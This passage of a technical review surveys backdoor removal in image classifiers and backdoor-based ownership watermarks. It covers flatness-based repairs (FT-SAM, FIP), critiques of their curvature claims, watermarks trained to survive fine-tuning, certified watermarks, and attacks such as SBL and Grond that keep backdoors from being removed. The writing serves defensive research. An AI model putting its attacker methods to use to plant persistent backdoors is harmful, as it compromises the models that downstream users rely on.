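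The other alternative was plain fine-tuning with a penalty on the squared weights, which shrinks them without seeking flatness. One setting reduced the blended backdoor's ASR to 7.73% with 91.80% clean accuracy, close to FT-SAM's result, but left a smooth, low-frequency trigger with an ASR of 33.13%. Doubling the penalty lowered that to 13.59%, but a further fivefold increase reduced clean accuracy to 36%. Shrinking the weights therefore seems to account for part of the repair, although a simple penalty is hard to tune when the user can't measure ASR. Zhu and colleagues analyzed weight norms and gradients rather than curvature, so their results don't separate the effect of flatness from the effect of smaller weights.

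### The sharp-minimum finding

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) measured curvature in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* by training clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers and computing the largest Hessian eigenvalue of each. The eigenvalue was about 20 for a clean model and between 564 and 716 for models backdoored with four common attacks. The gap was clearest after about 100 epochs, when clean accuracy and ASR had nearly reached their final levels.

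They argue that a backdoored network ends up in a sharper minimum because it has to fit both clean and poisoned data. They conjecture that fine-tuning on clean data removes the backdoor if it moves the model to a flatter minimum.

To save computation, their repair changes only the last layer. Plain gradient descent did badly at this. After 100 passes over the clean data, the BadNets backdoor still had an ASR of 98.27%, and the largest eigenvalue was still 556. They replaced it with natural gradient descent, which uses the full Fisher information matrix $F$:

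$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, F^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta), \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\nabla \log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big].$$

The diagonal entries of $F$ are the sensitivities of the individual weights. Multiplying the gradient by $F^{-1}$ shortens the step in directions where the outputs respond strongly and lengthens it where they respond weakly. The matrix has a row and a column for every weight it covers. For the 5,120 weights in the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network, it has 26 million entries, but for all eleven million weights of a typical network it would have about 120 trillion. With this optimizer and a penalty that protects clean accuracy, the same last-layer repair reduced the ASR to 1.86% and the largest eigenvalue to 2.79.

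### Putting flatness into the objective

A year later, the group built flatness directly into the repair. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, begin with the idea of minimizing the clean loss plus the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Since computing the Hessian at every step would take too long, they use the trace of the Fisher matrix in its place. The objective of their repair, FIP, is

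$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) \;+\; \eta_F \operatorname{Tr} F(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_i\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2 .$$

Here $\bar\theta$ denotes the backdoored model's weights, $\bar F_i$ is the sensitivity of weight $i$ in that model, and $\eta_F$ and $\eta_r$ set the strength of the two added terms. The trace equals the average squared length of the gradient on a single clean example, so the second term favors weights at which individual clean examples produce small gradients.

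The third term, the penalty that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used against forgetting, preserves performance on the clean task. The user computes $\bar F_i$ on clean images, so the penalty leaves weights that matter only for triggered images nearly free to change.

Karim and colleagues use a faster version for most of their results. It factors each layer's weight matrix into singular vectors and singular values and trains only the singular values. In a layer with 819,200 weights, this leaves 256 numbers to adjust. A CIFAR-10 repair then takes about 21 seconds instead of 92.

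FIP's main advantage over FT-SAM is in clean accuracy. Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, FIP lowered clean accuracy by an average of 2.28 points and FT-SAM by 4.53, while their average ASR reductions were similar, at 95.86 and 94.29 points. The pattern was the same on ImageNet. The difference grew when clean data was scarce. With ten clean images, one per class, FIP kept 83.82% clean accuracy and reduced the BadNets ASR to 7.38%, while FT-SAM kept 74.10% and reduced the ASR to 10.46%.

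The hardest CIFAR-10 attack, whose trigger combines ordinary image features, still had an ASR of 14.60% after FIP. Even when the model no longer assigns the attacker's label to a triggered image, it may still misclassify the image. After FIP, the model correctly classified 86.82% of triggered images for BadNets but only 60.64% for this attack.

Karim and colleagues also repaired an English-to-German translation model that produced attacker-chosen text after trigger words such as "cf". They measured the result with BLEU, which scores the overlap between a translation and a reference text. BLEU fell from 99.2 to 3.0 on the triggered test set, where a high score means the attack works, but only from 27.0 to 26.6 on ordinary sentences.

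### Does flatness remove the backdoor?

Flatness and backdoor removal go together in both papers. The table combines their CIFAR-10 results for BadNets.

| Model | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Trace | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 573.8 | 6,625.8 | 100% | 92.96% |
| Plain fine-tuning, last layer only | 556.1 | 6,726.3 | 98.27% | 90.17% |
| Plain fine-tuning, all layers | 4.42 | 25.36 | 4.87% | 85.92% |
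| FIP | 2.79 | 16.94 | 1.86% | 89.32% |

Plain fine-tuning of all layers, with no term for flatness, also ended at a flat point and removed most of the backdoor. The low curvature could therefore result from whatever removes the backdoor, rather than cause the removal.

A more direct test is to run FIP without the Fisher trace. This raised the BadNets ASR from 1.86% to 5.54%, and ASR stayed below 7% for all eight attacks in the comparison. The trace term lowers ASR by a few points, but fine-tuning accounts for most of the reduction in these experiments. Removing the protective penalty instead of the trace term lowered clean accuracy by two to three points and changed ASR very little.

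A flatness term adds little where plain fine-tuning already removes most of the backdoor. Plain fine-tuning cut the blended backdoor's success rate to about 5% in Karim and colleagues' experiments, but only to 82.22% in Zhu and colleagues'. Their setups differed in several ways, including that Karim and colleagues blended in the trigger image twice as strongly.

Karim and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that the repaired models were also much flatter than a model that never had a backdoor, with an eigenvalue of 2.7, versus 20.1 for the clean model. A model evidently doesn't have to be that flat to be free of a backdoor.

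### What the curvature figures measure

The eigenvalues depend on the images and labels used in the loss. In the 2023 paper, Karim and colleagues describe this data as the clean training set. In the 2024 paper, they describe it as training images, including triggered ones, with their correct labels. They use a single batch of 200 images, so about 20 would carry the trigger at the usual poisoning rate. A stop sign with a yellow square would be labeled a stop sign in this loss, although the attacker trained the model to classify it as something else.

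A working backdoor gives the wrong answer on those images, so their loss is high. The backdoored model is therefore not at a minimum of the loss whose curvature they measured, sharp or otherwise. Karim and colleagues chose correct labels deliberately, on the grounds that the anomaly in a backdoor is the pairing of the trigger with the attacker's label. But this choice can make a backdoored model look sharp simply because its backdoor works. For one image, the Hessian of the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

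$$H = J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J \;+\; \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla^2 z_k .$$

$z_k$ is the network's raw score for class $k$, $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to that class, $y_k$ is 1 if $k$ is the label and 0 otherwise, and $J$ holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. The second part almost vanishes when the network confidently predicts the label, because every $p_k - y_k$ is then close to zero.

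On a triggered image with its correct label, the backdoored model has $p_k - y_k$ close to $+1$ for the attacker's class and $-1$ for the correct class, which gives the second part its full weight. That part shrinks again once a repair makes the model answer correctly. Some of the drop in the largest eigenvalue could therefore follow automatically from the drop in ASR. Neither paper's figures describe the curvature of the backdoor loss, which uses the attacker's label, so they can't show how far a repair must move the weights before the backdoor fails.

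The source of the figures is also in some doubt. For four attacks, the 2024 paper's FIP rows have the same eigenvalues, traces and ASRs, to the last digit, as the 2023 paper's rows for last-layer repair. In all sixteen entries, the 2024 paper's rows for a pruning repair also have the same digits after the decimal point as the 2023 paper's rows for full fine-tuning, although most of the whole numbers differ. For example, the largest eigenvalue for BadNets is 8.42 in one and 4.42 in the other. Separate experiments would almost never agree in this way, so there may be an error in labeling or transcription. The experiments need to be rerun independently before the exact figures can support much of an argument.

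### The theoretical argument

Karim and colleagues back up the measurements with a theorem about how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. For a given kind of image, suppose that

$$\|\nabla \ell(x,\theta_1) - \nabla \ell(x,\theta_2)\| \;\le\; L\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$$

for every pair of weight settings. The constant $L$ is then a ceiling on the curvature. Write $L_c$ for the ceiling on clean images and $L_b$ for the ceiling on triggered images with their correct labels. They argue that a small change to a few backdoor-related weights makes the model ignore the trigger, which changes the gradient on triggered images a lot and the gradient on clean images very little. They conclude that $L_b > L_c$ and that a backdoored model is therefore sharper than a clean one.

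A higher upper bound on curvature does not prove higher curvature. A backdoored model could have a bound of 100 and an actual curvature of 3, while a clean model had a bound of 10 and an actual curvature of 8. Karim and colleagues choose the smallest valid bounds, but this doesn't solve the problem, because each bound still covers every weight setting under consideration, while the claim is about the one setting where training stopped.

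The argument also assumes that a small change in the weights is enough to switch the backdoor off. This may be true of many conventional backdoors, but an attacker removes this fragility by flattening the backdoor loss. Because the theorem assumes that backdoors are fragile, it can't show that backdoors in general are sharp.

The step from curvature to Fisher information has gaps as well. Karim and colleagues use the chain

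$$\lambda_{\max}(H) \;\le\; \operatorname{Tr}(H) \;\approx\; \operatorname{Tr}(F).$$

The inequality holds if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. It can fail otherwise. With eigenvalues of 10 and $-8$, for example, the trace is only 2. Negative eigenvalues can come from the second part of the Hessian above, which is largest where the model disagrees with the labels. The inequality is therefore more likely to hold for clean images that the model already fits than for triggered images with their correct labels.

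The approximation requires labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities, but FIP uses the dataset's labels. If the earlier yes-or-no model with one weight assigns 99% probability to the correct answer at $x = 1$, the squared gradient is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, while the curvature is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, about a hundred times larger. So a small Fisher trace, as FIP computes it, doesn't guarantee low curvature. The trace may still be a useful penalty, and the measured ASRs don't depend on the chain being valid. Karim and colleagues say they have no guarantee that FIP removes a backdoor.

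### An attacker who smooths the model first

If sharpness makes a backdoor removable, an attacker should be able to protect the backdoor by training a smoother model. Karim and colleagues tested this with BadNets on CIFAR-10. Their attacker knows about the FIP defense and adds its smoothness penalty to the backdoor training. The user then applies the fast version of FIP.

| Weight of the attacker's smoothness penalty | ASR before repair | Clean accuracy before | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy after |
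|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 92.96% | 1.86% | 89.32% |
| 0.05 | 95.87% | 92.52% | 3.61% | 86.91% |
| 0.1 | 87.74% | 92.26% | 5.37% | 86.14% |
| 0.5 | 76.04% | 91.68% | 6.95% | 85.73% |

Smoothing made the backdoor harder to plant and gave it only slight protection against repair. At the strongest setting, the ASR after repair was about 9% of its initial value, compared with about 2% without smoothing. Repair also reduced clean accuracy by 6.0 points instead of 3.6. Both changes are in the direction the attackers' hypothesis predicts, but repair still removed nearly all of the backdoor.

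The test covers one simple trigger, and the results don't include the curvature of the smoothed models, so it is hard to know how flat they became. If the penalty acted on the loss over the whole training mixture, most of that loss came from clean images, so smoothing it may not have widened the basin of the backdoor loss. The two-stage training of Pham and colleagues is a harder test, and FT-SAM fails against it.

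### Later tests with other data and other attacks

Most of the results above assume that the user has clean images from the same source as the training data. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the source of these images and tested seven repairs, including FT-SAM, using clean sets equal to 5% of the training data.

With held-out CIFAR-10 images, FT-SAM reduced the BadNets ASR to 1.22% and left clean accuracy at 90.20%. With ImageNet images instead, ASR was lower, at 0.80%, but clean accuracy fell to 79.66%. Plain fine-tuning left clean accuracy lower still, at 76.42%. The blended backdoor kept an ASR of about 10% after FT-SAM with the ImageNet images.

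The damage was far greater on Tiny ImageNet, where Wei and colleagues used images from a generative model. After FT-SAM, the BadNets ASR was 0.04% and clean accuracy was 15.39%. A classifier that is wrong on most ordinary images will rarely give the attacker's label either, so the low ASR is weak evidence of how well the repair works.

They recovered part of the lost clean accuracy by slightly adjusting each image before the repair, so that the backdoored model classified it correctly with more confidence. This raised clean accuracy from 79.66% to 86.99% in the CIFAR-10 case and from 15.39% to 39.62% on Tiny ImageNet, with little change in ASR.

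Wei and colleagues also found that clean images from the model's own training set preserved accuracy best but sometimes removed less of the backdoor, as with plain fine-tuning against the blended trigger. They think unfamiliar images probably help by pushing the weights farther from the backdoored starting point. If so, how far the weights move, rather than how flat the loss is where they end up, would be an important part of the cure. This explanation also fits Zhu and colleagues' observation that plain fine-tuning fails when the weights hardly move.

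Attacks that avoid large, conspicuous neurons pose a different challenge. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defenses. Many of the attacks hide the trigger in the image or make triggered images look normal in the network's internal features. Defenses that work on the weights still removed these backdoors easily because they relied on a few prominent neurons.

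Xu and colleagues then designed an attack called Grond, which repeatedly finds and prunes such neurons during training so that the backdoor spreads across the network. It held up better than all 12 earlier attacks against four pruning repairs and five fine-tuning repairs, including FT-SAM. Adding the same pruning step to other attacks made most of them harder to remove too. Grond limits prominent weights but has no term for flatness, which suggests that FT-SAM's success against ordinary backdoors depends a good deal on their being concentrated in a few large neurons.

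## Backdoor watermarks trained to withstand weight changes

A company that releases a model's weights may plant a backdoor as proof of ownership. For example, it could train an image classifier to label any photograph with the word "TEST" printed on it as an airplane. If a competitor later offers a suspiciously similar service, the company can submit some of these photographs and check how many are labeled as airplanes. Tom Goldstein, who helped to develop one such watermark, explains in UMIACS's *Creating an Unremovable Watermark to Protect Intellectual Property* that a model somebody built on their own would not have these behaviors by chance.

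A thief who has copied the weights will want to remove the watermark without losing clean accuracy. The thief has some clean data but does not know the trigger, just like a user trying to repair a backdoored model, and both would start by fine-tuning. The owner, like a backdoor attacker, wants the backdoor to survive, but it need not survive intact. If an unmarked model classifies 1% of the "TEST" images as airplanes, an ASR of 50% in a stolen copy is still strong evidence of theft.

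### Distances to a model without the watermark

In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how far someone who steals a watermarked model must move its weights to remove the watermark. They express this distance relative to the size of the weights, $\|\theta - \theta_w\| / \|\theta_w\|$, where $\theta_w$ is the watermarked model. Forty steps of fine-tuning on clean data moved an ordinary watermarked classifier by 0.14 and reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to a low value, while clean accuracy stayed high. They then moved the same model along the gradient of the backdoor loss, the direction in which that loss initially rises fastest. The ASR was close to zero within a distance of 0.03.

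Both figures are upper limits. The model had moved 0.14 when fine-tuning stopped, but the watermark may have failed earlier. The other direction was the steepest only at the starting point, so a search that updated the direction as it went might find a watermark-free model closer than 0.03.

A thief can't compute the direction that harms the watermark without triggered images. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the clean loss and damages the watermark only as a side effect, so it is unsurprising that fine-tuning traveled almost five times as far. A random direction should be much less harmful still, because in $d$ dimensions a random step of length $r$ typically has a component of only about $r/\sqrt{d}$ along any one chosen direction. For a network with 11.2 million weights and a step of 0.14, that component is about 0.00004.

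*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested watermarks in image generators against random perturbations of the weights, which Gan and colleagues did not measure. In one case, a random perturbation needed a magnitude of 0.009 to cause a noticeable drop in detection, while an adversarial one needed only 0.0003. The two studies use different scales, so only the ratio of thirty between these magnitudes can be applied to Gan and colleagues' results. Chen and colleagues found that the ordinary abilities of language models also withstand larger random perturbations than adversarial ones.

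Surviving random noise is therefore a fairly weak test of a watermark. Surviving the most damaging weight change of the same size is much harder, and probably harder than surviving fine-tuning.

### Training against the worst nearby weights

Gan and colleagues train the watermark to survive the worst direction. Their objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) \;+\; \alpha \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon\|\theta\|} L_{\text{bd}}(\theta+\delta)\,\Big],$$

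where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the watermark and $\epsilon$ is the relative radius, 0.02 in their main experiments on CIFAR-10. Each training step applies SAM's two gradient computations to the backdoor loss alone, then adds the resulting gradient to the ordinary clean gradient.

Ordinary SAM would shift the weights along the gradient of the whole loss. Suppose a model has two weights, the clean gradient is $(3, 0)$ and the backdoor gradient is $(0, 1)$. With a radius of 0.1, SAM on the sum of the two losses steps to $(0.095, 0.032)$, which mostly raises the clean loss. Gan and colleagues' method steps to $(0, 0.1)$, so the whole perturbation attacks the watermark. SAM on the whole loss may also help the thief, because a flatter clean loss leaves more room to move the weights without losing accuracy. But Gan and colleagues did not run SAM as a comparison, so they have not measured either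 advantage of their method.

The first version of the method made the watermark easier to remove. Gan and colleagues traced this to batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. For each channel it computes

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \text{a small constant}}},$$

with the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ taken from the current batch of images. The method had been passing watermark images through the network in batches of their own. Suppose the watermark images average 3 in some channel, while clean images average 0 with a variance of 1. In a batch of its own kind, a typical watermark image enters the next layer as 0. Among clean images, the same image enters as 3. The training was protecting the watermark in a network that normalized its signals one way, while the thief was fine-tuning a network that normalized them another way.

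They found a clear mismatch of this kind in the ninth layer of their network. To correct it, they normalized watermark images with the mean and variance of a clean batch. An ordinary watermark had an average ASR of 40.4% after six removal methods. Worst-case training alone lowered this average to 17.4%, and the clean statistics alone gave 36.8%. Using both gave 89.8%.

### Which removal methods the watermark survives

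In the main experiments, the thief had 20% of the original CIFAR-10 training data, and the owner had not used that portion. The table shows results for the "TEST" watermark, averaged over three runs.

| Removal method | ASR, ordinary watermark | Clean accuracy | ASR, worst-case training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.56% | 93.86% | 99.87% | 93.42% |
| Fine-tuning | 56.78% | 91.80% | 96.63% | 91.72% |
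| Pruning inactive neurons, then fine-tuning | 74.58% | 92.19% | 98.44% | 91.81% |
| Pruning neurons sensitive to weight changes | 25.34% | 90.15% | 99.56% | 88.86% |
| Neural attention distillation | 48.14% | 90.39% | 90.76% | 89.79% |
| Path repair | 16.56% | 89.27% | 84.65% | 89.08% |
| Reconstructing the trigger, resetting neurons | 21.02% | 91.92% | 68.58% | 91.06% |

The contrast is largest for the method that prunes sensitive neurons, which makes sense because worst-case training removes the sensitivity this method relies on. Trigger reconstruction damages the trained watermark most. It targets the trigger itself, so it depends less on how the weights respond to small changes.

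Path repair here connects the stolen model to its own fine-tuned copy, as Zhao and colleagues did for a user with only one model. It removed most of the ordinary watermark, so the high ASR in the other column is evidence that the training made a difference. The comparison with SBL is weaker evidence because SBL also changes the order of training. Path repair also removed less of the watermark as the owner trained against a larger radius. With radii of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the ASR after path repair was 39.04%, 59.85%, 84.65% and 89.94%. The average ASR over all six methods leveled off at a radius of 0.02. Clean accuracy before removal stayed between 93.3% and 93.7%.

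The ASR after removal depended heavily on the type of watermark. It averaged about 94% when the owner used house-number photographs as the secret images, but only 54% when the trigger was a faint noise pattern, with 23.98% after distillation and 3.22% after trigger reconstruction. The ordinary noise watermark averaged only 14.5%.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, worst-case training of the "TEST" watermark lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Path repair left this watermark with an ASR of 71.93%, compared with 12.48% for the ordinary version, but pruning inactive neurons and then fine-tuning left it with only 21.46%. For the noise watermark on the same data, pruning sensitive neurons left an ASR of 95.52%, which is hard to interpret because clean accuracy was only 30.74%.

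Gan and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which makes a classifier's answers stable when the image changes slightly. It did not protect the watermark from fine-tuning, which lowered the ASR to 20.59% with one version and 46.24% with another, both below the ordinary watermark's 56.78%. Training a model to withstand input changes evidently does not make its watermark withstand weight changes.

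### Why it works beyond the trained radius

The trained radius of 0.02 is a seventh of the distance that fine-tuning covered in the earlier measurement, so the objective does not guarantee that the watermark will survive fine-tuning. It probably survives because fine-tuning does much less damage per unit of distance than the worst direction does. Plots around the trained model are consistent with this explanation. Its ASR stayed high over a wider area than the ordinary watermark's, especially along the harmful direction.

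Worst-case training also changed how the network represents watermark images. The images occupied a larger cluster in two-dimensional maps of the network's internal features, and Gan and colleagues suggest that a thief would need more effort to move all of them back to their original classes. This change may partly explain why the watermark survives, but the maps are only weak evidence because they distort distances.

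Gan and colleagues acknowledge that limiting how far the weights can move is a simplification. A real thief can move them as far as clean accuracy allows. *SEW* (2026), which tests another classifier watermark, reports the usual trade-off, in which fine-tuning at higher learning rates removes more of the watermark but also lowers clean accuracy more. In Gan and colleagues' main test, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by less than two points, and some thieves would accept a larger loss.

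### Watermarks with a certificate

Worst-case training relies on an approximate search, so it gives no guarantee about the directions the search misses. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) offers a proof for a different kind of ownership check. The owner makes many copies of the suspect model, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, and measures each copy's trigger accuracy, which is the share of the secret images that get the owner's label. The check's result is the median of these accuracies.

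If a thief moves the weights by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $\delta$ as well. When $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the median can't fall far. Write $q_p(\theta)$ for the trigger accuracy that a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies of $\theta$ fall below. Then

$$\operatorname{median}(\theta+\delta) \;\ge\; q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(\theta) \qquad \text{whenever } \|\delta\| < r,$$

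where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 1$, $\Phi(-1)$ is about 0.16. The owner therefore looks up the 16th percentile for the original model, and no change shorter than 1 can push the median below it.

Bansal and colleagues add random noise to the weights while training on the secret images, so that the noisy copies will have high trigger accuracy. The table shows the trigger accuracy they could guarantee for a text watermark on CIFAR-10, estimated from 10,000 noisy copies. The distances are absolute, so they are not comparable with Gan and colleagues' relative distances.

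| Noise level $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Distance 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.00% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 84.18% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 74% | 24% |

The same network had 89.3% clean accuracy with an ordinary watermark, so the guarantee costs three to five points.

Bansal and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning takes a model out of the guaranteed region within 0.03 to 0.3 of a pass over the thief's data. The first full pass moved the CIFAR-10 model's weights by 2.85 at the lower of two learning rates and by 19.93 at the higher. After ten passes, the distances were 8.45 and 45.73.

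They argue that the radius is still substantial, because an adversary trying to ruin the model can reduce its clean accuracy to 8.4% within a distance of 1.8. In their view, a certificate beyond that distance would be meaningless. But the 1.8 figure also describes a worst-case direction, this time for the clean loss. Fine-tuning moves the model by 20 or 40 and keeps it useful, so most of the models a thief would want lie well outside the certified region.

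#### What survives outside the certificate

On CIFAR-10, the noisy check still gave 100% trigger accuracy after fifty passes of fine-tuning at either rate. Queried without noise, the same model had trigger accuracy of only 9.40% and 10.94%, slightly below the 17.20% and 14.06% for an ordinary watermark. The owner needs the suspect model's weights to run the noisy check, and a thief who offers the model as an online service won't provide them.

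It is also unclear what the noisy check detects. If noise with $\sigma = 1$ is added to each of about eleven million weights, it moves each copy a distance of roughly 3,300 in weight space, much farther than any fine-tuning would. Such a copy may give the owner's label to almost every image, as may the networks in Zhao and colleagues' noise test. Bansal and colleagues don't report how often the copies give that label to ordinary images.

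A further experiment shows that the two checks depend on different parts of the network. After fine-tuning all layers, trigger accuracy was 96% in the noisy check and 15% in the check without noise. After fine-tuning only the last layer, it was 0% in the noisy check and 62% in the one without noise.

Gan and colleagues tested the same noise training without the noisy check, since they assume that the owner can only query the model. With this training, the average ASR after their six removal methods was 31.3%, below the ordinary watermark's 40.4%. Random noise rarely points in the harmful directions, which may explain why training against it gives so little protection. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the noise training also processes the secret images in separate batches but did not get the batch normalization correction that their own method needed.

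Later work extends the certificates. In *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note that a limit on total distance gives almost no protection when a thief can change every weight a little. In a network of eleven million weights, changing each by 0.0003 produces a distance of 1. They replace the Gaussian noise with a form of smoothing whose guaranteed radius does not shrink as the network grows. Qi and colleagues extend certificates to image generators and add more noise to the layers that prove fragile in a short fine-tuning run. Their proof also covers only bounded changes and requires the suspect model's weights.

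### A watermark from a single unrelated image

An owner may not have the training data, for instance when somebody else trained the model. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image*, add a watermark to a finished model using one photograph unlike anything in its training set, such as a busy city street. They cut the photograph into thousands of patches, paste a trigger onto a tenth of them, and fine-tune the model to give those the owner's label. The model learns to repeat its original answers on the remaining patches, which protects its clean accuracy.

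They also train against worst-case weight changes, but they compute the whole loss with the perturbed weights, including the term that preserves the original answers. Each layer has its own limit on the perturbation, up to 10% of the size of its weights on CIFAR-10.

Ordinary fine-tuning did not weaken the best CIFAR-10 watermark, whose ASR on triggered patches was 95.66% before and 96.78% after. A harsher removal method, which resets the last layer to random values and then fine-tunes the whole network, reduced the ASR to 57.52% and clean accuracy from 91.02% to 87.06%. When the watermark was trained without the worst-case perturbation, the same removal method reduced its ASR to 19.94%. For a second trigger, the ASR after removal was 24.19% with the perturbation and 12.81% without it.

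Part of the protection comes from using an unrelated image. When Yu and colleagues planted the first trigger in ordinary CIFAR-10 images instead, the ASR after the harsher method was 4.13%. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 images probably changes the model's predictions on city-street patches less than its predictions on other CIFAR-10 images. The gap was even wider for one watermark on traffic signs, where the ASR after fine-tuning was 67.72% on the patches and 0.51% on triggered signs. However, that watermark had never worked well on the signs.

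This watermark also survived when the thief trained a new network to copy the model's answers, with an ASR of 95.47% on CIFAR-10. The copy starts from its own weights, so a flat region around the original can't directly explain the watermark's survival. Yu and colleagues think the answers carry the watermark into the copy.

### Faded watermarks that come back

These schemes did less well in an independent comparison. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, tested five of them on CIFAR-10, including Gan and colleagues' and Bansal and colleagues' training methods. They used four kinds of secret image, two kinds of network and three learning rates for the thief's fine-tuning. Every scheme lost trigger accuracy, and none was consistently better than the others, though Gan and colleagues' method held up well on a vision transformer when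 the learning rate was low.

The setups differ too much to say which result is more typical. Ngo and colleagues used only 200 secret images and fine-tuned with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Their learning rates were smaller than Gan and colleagues', but the two groups' optimizers move the weights by different amounts at the same learning rate. Bansal and colleagues also attacked with Adam, and they measured a displacement of 19.93 in a single pass at a learning rate equal to Ngo and colleagues' highest. Displacement would be a better basis for comparison than learning rate, but neither Ngo and colleagues nor Gan and colleagues report it for their main tests.

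Ngo and colleagues then continued training the models whose watermarks had faded, using the owner's original clean data and none of the secret images. In many cases the watermark came back, sometimes to 100% trigger accuracy. Recovery was clearest when the secret images came from an unrelated dataset and when the thief had used the lowest learning rate. Watermarks that used images with text printed on them recovered poorly, and in some cases their trigger accuracy fell further. When the thief had used higher learning rates, trigger accuracy often swung between high and low values.

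Ngo and colleagues explain the recovery by the shape of the loss basin. The owner's training ends at a point in the basin that fits both the clean data and the secret images, and mild fine-tuning may move the model up the side of the basin without taking it out. Training on the original data then pulls the model back toward that point, where the watermark works. In their plots of the backdoor loss, the path of the weights usually turns sharply toward lower loss when this retraining begins. The plots reduce millions of dimensions to two, and they note that the losses shown for earlier points on the path do not match the true losses well.

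The method failed on networks that a thief had trained to copy the model's answers. This fits the explanation, since there is no reason to expect a new network to be in the original basin. However, recovering the watermark is evidence of theft only if the same retraining would not produce the watermark in an unmarked model. Ngo and colleagues assume this and do not report testing it.

Gan and colleagues' results may show a trace of the same effect. Forty steps of fine-tuning reduced an ordinary watermark to a low ASR, but thirty epochs at the same initial learning rate, reduced in stages, left the ordinary "TEST" watermark with an ASR of 56.78%. The large early steps may have suppressed the watermark, and the smaller later ones may have let part of it return.

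## Sequential backdoor learning on image classifiers

Gan and colleagues protected their watermark by training it against harmful changes to the weights. An attacker can also fine-tune the model on clean data before releasing it, as a defender would to repair it. Pham and colleagues combine both ideas in sequential backdoor learning (SBL), which plants the backdoor with SAM and then trains on clean images while limiting what the model forgets. On CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs, their backdoors survived almost intact after every kind of fine-tuning they tried. They also trained models with only SAM or only the clean stage, which helps to separate the effects of flatness and clean training.

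### A mixed stage and a clean stage

The attacker splits the training images into a large mixed set $D_0$, which contains clean and poisoned images, and a small clean set $D_1$. In the mixed stage, the attacker trains on $D_0$ with SAM and reaches weights $\theta_0$. The clean stage starts from those weights and continues on $D_1$:

$$\theta_B = \arg\min_\theta\; L(D_1;\theta) + R(\theta_0,\theta).$$

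The term $R$ penalizes forgetting. Without it, the clean stage is ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, which removes many conventional backdoors. To reduce this risk, the attacker takes much smaller steps than in the mixed stage and can use the trigger to check that the backdoor still works. The attacker aims to finish most of the adjustment to clean-only data while the model is still inside the backdoor basin, so the user's fine-tuning should then change little.

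SAM here uses the loss over the whole mixture, unlike Gan and colleagues' training, so its perturbations aren't necessarily the ones that harm the backdoor most.

### Four versions of the clean stage

The simplest version has no constraint and relies on small steps to preserve the backdoor. The other three use methods from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones.

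**Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)**, introduced by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, penalizes moving sensitive weights. The penalty here is $R = \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_{0,j})^2$, where $F_j$ is the sensitivity of weight $j$. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the loss if its sensitivity is 4, but only 0.0004 if its sensitivity is 0.04. Pham and colleagues compute the sensitivities on $D_0$, which includes triggered images, so weights that only the backdoor uses can count as important. This is not the case in Karim and colleagues' repair.

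**Logit anchoring** penalizes differences between the network's raw class scores on clean images and the scores $\theta_0$ gave. The paper's formula sums the differences without squaring them, so a rise of 2 for one class would cancel a fall of 2 for another. The experiments presumably used a squared or absolute difference. Anchoring never uses a triggered image, so it can protect the backdoor only indirectly, by keeping the rest of the network's behavior close to what it was.

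**Gradient projection** uses a stored sample of images from $D_0$. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient $g$ on new clean images and a reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on stored ones. If $g^\top g_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, a downhill step on the clean images would raise the loss on the stored images, and the attacker replaces $g$ with

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^\top g_{\text{ref}}}\; g_{\text{ref}} .$$

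For example, take $g = (3, -1)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (0, 2)$. Their dot product is $-2$, so the two gradients conflict, and the projection gives $(3, 0)$. The step changes the first weight and leaves the second unchanged. The stored images come from the mixed set and still restrict the direction of each step, so this version is not strictly a clean-only stage.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

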